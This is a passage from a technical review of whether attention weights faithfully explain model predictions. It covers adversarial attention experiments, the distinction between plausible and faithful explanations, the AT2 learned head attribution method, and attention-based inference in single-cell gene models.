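For the fourth test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole adversarial models instead of searching for new weights one text at a time. Training rewarded each model for matching the original's predictions and for putting its attention elsewhere. The resulting models had F1 scores within 0.01 of the originals and clearly different attention weights. Pushing the weights further apart usually made the predictions match less closely, a tradeoff that the search by Jain and Wallace had largely hidden. The weights from these more extreme adversaries mostly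 worked poorly as guides for the simpler model, as the last row shows.

They took this as evidence that the adversarial weights miss something the original ones capture. But the adversarial LSTM for film reviews itself scored 0.905, while the simpler model scored only 0.700 with the same weights. This is probably because the LSTM had stored the sentiment at unremarkable words and then attended to them. Its weights may accurately describe where its classifier reads from and still be useless to a model without context. So the third and fourth tests show whether weights pick out informative words, not whether a particular model's output depended on them.

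Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledged that their own adversarial models should make anyone cautious about looking to attention weights for the one true explanation of a prediction.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Part of the disagreement was about the word "explanation". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that earlier work had often confused. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A heat map that highlights "waste" in a negative review is plausible whether or not the model used the word.

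They argue that the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of the prediction, and believes that the explanation describes the model's reasoning.

Checking whether explanations make people better at their jobs does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though every heat map would be false. For the same reason, they say that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement of the explanations or on human labels. People can say which words ought to matter, but the model may have used others.

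They also identify the assumptions behind common tests of faithfulness, which helps to locate the dispute:

| Assumption | Where it comes in |
|---|---|
| A model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs reasoned similarly | Jain and Wallace's alternative weights for a single text |
| Two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way | Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial models |
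| Some parts of the input matter more, and each part contributes independently | Serrano and Smith's erasures |

None of the three assumptions is reliable. Two models could make the same predictions by different means, such as the two mechanisms for induction described earlier, and faithful explanations of those models should then differ. The third assumption fails whenever a text repeats its evidence, as in the questions about sport.

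Jacovi and Goldberg collected criteria for faithfulness that others were using, declined to endorse all of them, and left an exact definition as a challenge for the field. Kadem and Zheng wrongly credit them with turning faithfulness into testable criteria. Jacovi and Goldberg did argue that asking whether a method is faithful, yes or no, is unproductive, because any simplified explanation will fail on some input. They wanted to know how faithful a method is for a given model and task.

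### From one attention layer to hundreds of heads

The 2019 experiments mostly concern classifiers with a single attention layer, and Serrano and Smith warned that models with many heads might behave differently. Some of the results carry over to transformers anyway.

Transformers also have the problem of mixed context, and it is probably worse in them because they mix the words again at every layer, while an LSTM mixes them once before its attention layer.

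Non-uniqueness also carries over when the text is long enough. In GPT-2 small, a head's mixture of values has 64 numbers. At position 100 the head has 100 weights, and keeping the mixture and the sum of the weights constant imposes at most 65 conditions, so the weights can change in at least 35 independent ways without affecting the head's output. Because this follows from counting alone, it is true of important and unimportant heads alike, which is another reason not to infer from the existence of alternatives that the weights don't matter.

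The numbers apply only to the models tested, so a τ of 0.37 for an LSTM is not evidence about Llama. Counting changed decisions also works better for a classifier with five classes than for a language model, where, as Serrano and Smith noted, almost any change might alter the next word.

A transformer with a thousand heads has a thousand sets of attention weights, which must be combined to fit in a single heat map, a problem the LSTMs did not have. Many researchers average them, but an average counts a head that contributes nothing to the answer as much as one that copies the answer. *Robustness is Important* (2025), for instance, averages over the heads of Llama 3 8B and offers the uneven result as a plausible explanation of why the model's numerical predictions are so sensitive.

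### Learning which heads to trust

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, replaced the plain average with a learned one. Their method, AT2, gives every head a coefficient θ, so Llama 3.1 8B needs 1,024 of them. The score of a source s, which can be a token or a sentence in the prompt, is:

score(s) = Σ_heads θ_head × (attention from the answer to s)

The attention term adds up the head's weights on the tokens of s and averages over the tokens of the answer. To find the coefficients, they measured what the sources actually do:

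1. Take 2,000 prompts and let the model answer them.
2. For each prompt, block a random half or so of the tokens, in every layer and head, and record how probable the original answer still is. Repeat this 32 times with different tokens.
3. Choose the coefficients so that the scores of the tokens left in place predict these probabilities as well as possible.

This takes about 64,000 runs of the model but only has to be done once. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half as long as a single run, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights.

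One of their prompts describes an American football game and asks for the length of Neil Rackers' shortest field goal. Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, answers and then lists all three distances, 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 attends to exactly those numbers in the prompt, but heads in layers 6 and 25 attend to seemingly unrelated words. Average attention gives its highest score to an apparently arbitrary token, while AT2 gives high scores to the relevant tokens.

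Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on summaries and question answering with Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-Mini. They also used it to trace a DeepSeek reasoning model's answers to its written thoughts. In one test they deleted the five highest-scoring sources and measured how far the answer's probability fell, and in another they deleted random sets of sources and checked how well the scores predicted the effects. AT2 did better than average attention and gradients in both tests. It roughly matched a method that runs many deletions for each answer to fit a new set of scores. Average attention did particularly poorly for Phi-3.5-Mini, which shows that averaging had obscured information contained in the attention weights.

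The coefficients also worked about as well when they came from a general dataset as from the task itself, so they seem to reflect lasting differences between heads. But a large coefficient doesn't show that a head produced the answer, because the head could just attend to the same words as the heads that did.

### Maps that look structured after scrambling

In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) report a failed attempt to use attention to learn how language models represent abstraction. They hoped to find it in the attention weights between words such as "Labradoodle" and "dog". They extracted attention patterns from every layer and head, drew the usual heat maps and arcs, and then tested the assumptions behind them.

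Two results led the researchers to give up on attention patterns, concluding that they cannot serve as stable evidence of relations between words. First, by the middle layers, the vector at a position no longer pointed in nearly the same direction as its token's original embedding. Second, the attention maps still looked linguistically structured when the researchers shuffled the embeddings, swapped positions or added noise to the attention scores.

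The second result is a good warning about plausibility, since an attention map that looks equally convincing after scrambling can't be evidence of what the model does with the words. But Abdelhalim and colleagues give no figures for either attention result and no measure of how structured a pattern is. Some structure should survive scrambling, including the stripes from previous-token heads and attention sinks, which depend mostly on position.

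The first result also supports less than they conclude, because a vector that has changed direction can still identify its token, as it usually does in BERT. Their findings rule out reading relations between words directly from a heat map, but not using a method like AT2, which checks its scores against the effect of removing the words.

### Attention between genes

Biologists have used attention more ambitiously. Single-cell foundation models are transformers trained on measurements of gene activity in millions of individual cells, with genes as tokens instead of words. If such a model attends strongly from one gene to another, some researchers infer that one regulates the other.

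Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested this on two such models, scGPT and Geneformer. The main test used laboratory data in which scientists had silenced one gene at a time and recorded which others changed. A good score should rank the genes that changed above those that did not. The AUROC is the probability that it does so for a random pair, with 0.5 for guessing:

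| What ranks the genes | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Geneformer's attention, layer 13 | 0.704 |
| Plain correlation between the two genes' activity | 0.703 |
| How much each gene's activity varies between cells | 0.881 |
| Three simple statistics per gene, combined | 0.895 |

The two best rows use no information about which gene the scientists had silenced. Genes whose activity varies a lot are more likely to change, whichever gene is silenced. In a test with 559,720 pairs of genes, adding attention to the three statistics lowered the AUROC by 0.0004. In a second cell type, attention clearly beat correlation (0.747 against 0.658), but adding it to the simple statistics raised the AUROC by only 0.0001.

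Kendiukhov also removed the heads whose patterns best matched a database of known gene regulation. Removing up to 50 of the 324 had no significant effect on the AUROC, while removing 20 random heads lowered it slightly, to 0.697. In an online summary, *mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models*, Kendiukhov concludes that the heads most aligned with known regulation are the most dispensable.

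This conclusion is doubtful. The starting value in the removal tests, 0.704, is also the AUROC of the attention weights in layer 13. If the tests scored those same weights, removing anything that runs after they were computed could not have changed the result. That would explain why it stayed at exactly 0.704 when every head in layer 14, or the MLP layers from 13 to 15, was removed. The match with known regulation is also strongest in late layers, so many of the selected heads may have come too late to affect the score, while random heads would often come earlier.

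The comparison with simple baselines doesn't depend on the removal tests and is much stronger. But it compares attention with biology, not with what the model does, so it doesn't settle whether attention is a faithful explanation. Attention can't reveal regulation that the model never learned. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examined the residual streams of the same two models and found little sign of causal regulation there either. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) cites recent benchmarks in which such models do not consistently beat simpler methods at predicting the effects of changing a gene. The problem may therefore lie largely in the models. Kendiukhov also acknowledges that no decisive positive control shows the tests would detect causal regulation if attention contained it.

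Attention in Geneformer matched known contacts between proteins in early layers and known regulation in late layers. For 7 of 18 regulatory genes, the attention weights identified targets reliably better than chance. However, this information did not improve the predictions.

### The strongest case on each side

Defenders of attention can now cite AT2, which uses attention weights alone to predict the effect of deleting text about as well as methods that need dozens of extra runs for each answer. Attention is also part of the mechanism that produces the answer, unlike an explanation that a second model writes afterwards. If every route from a word to the answer includes an attention weight of zero, the answer cannot depend on that word. Defenders can also check individual cases. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which predicts the laws that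 apply to a legal case, uses attention over sentences as its explanation and then tests whether removing the highest-weighted sentences changes the prediction.

Critics can reply that in both examples the evidence comes from deleting text. AT2 can pick out the reliable heads only because it uses the results of 64,000 runs with missing text. Someone looking at the attention patterns for the football question doesn't have those results, and the heat map for the head in layer 6 is as definite as the one for the head in layer 19. The scores also show only which words mattered, not whether the model copied a number, compared it with others or used it in some other way.

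The critics are right about raw weights, and their argument is stronger for transformers than for LSTMs because averaging over heads adds another source of error. But in the models Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested, attention weights clearly do contain usable information about what an output depended on. Their deletion tests also come close to what Jacovi and Goldberg asked for, since the tests measure how faithful the scores are for a particular model and task.
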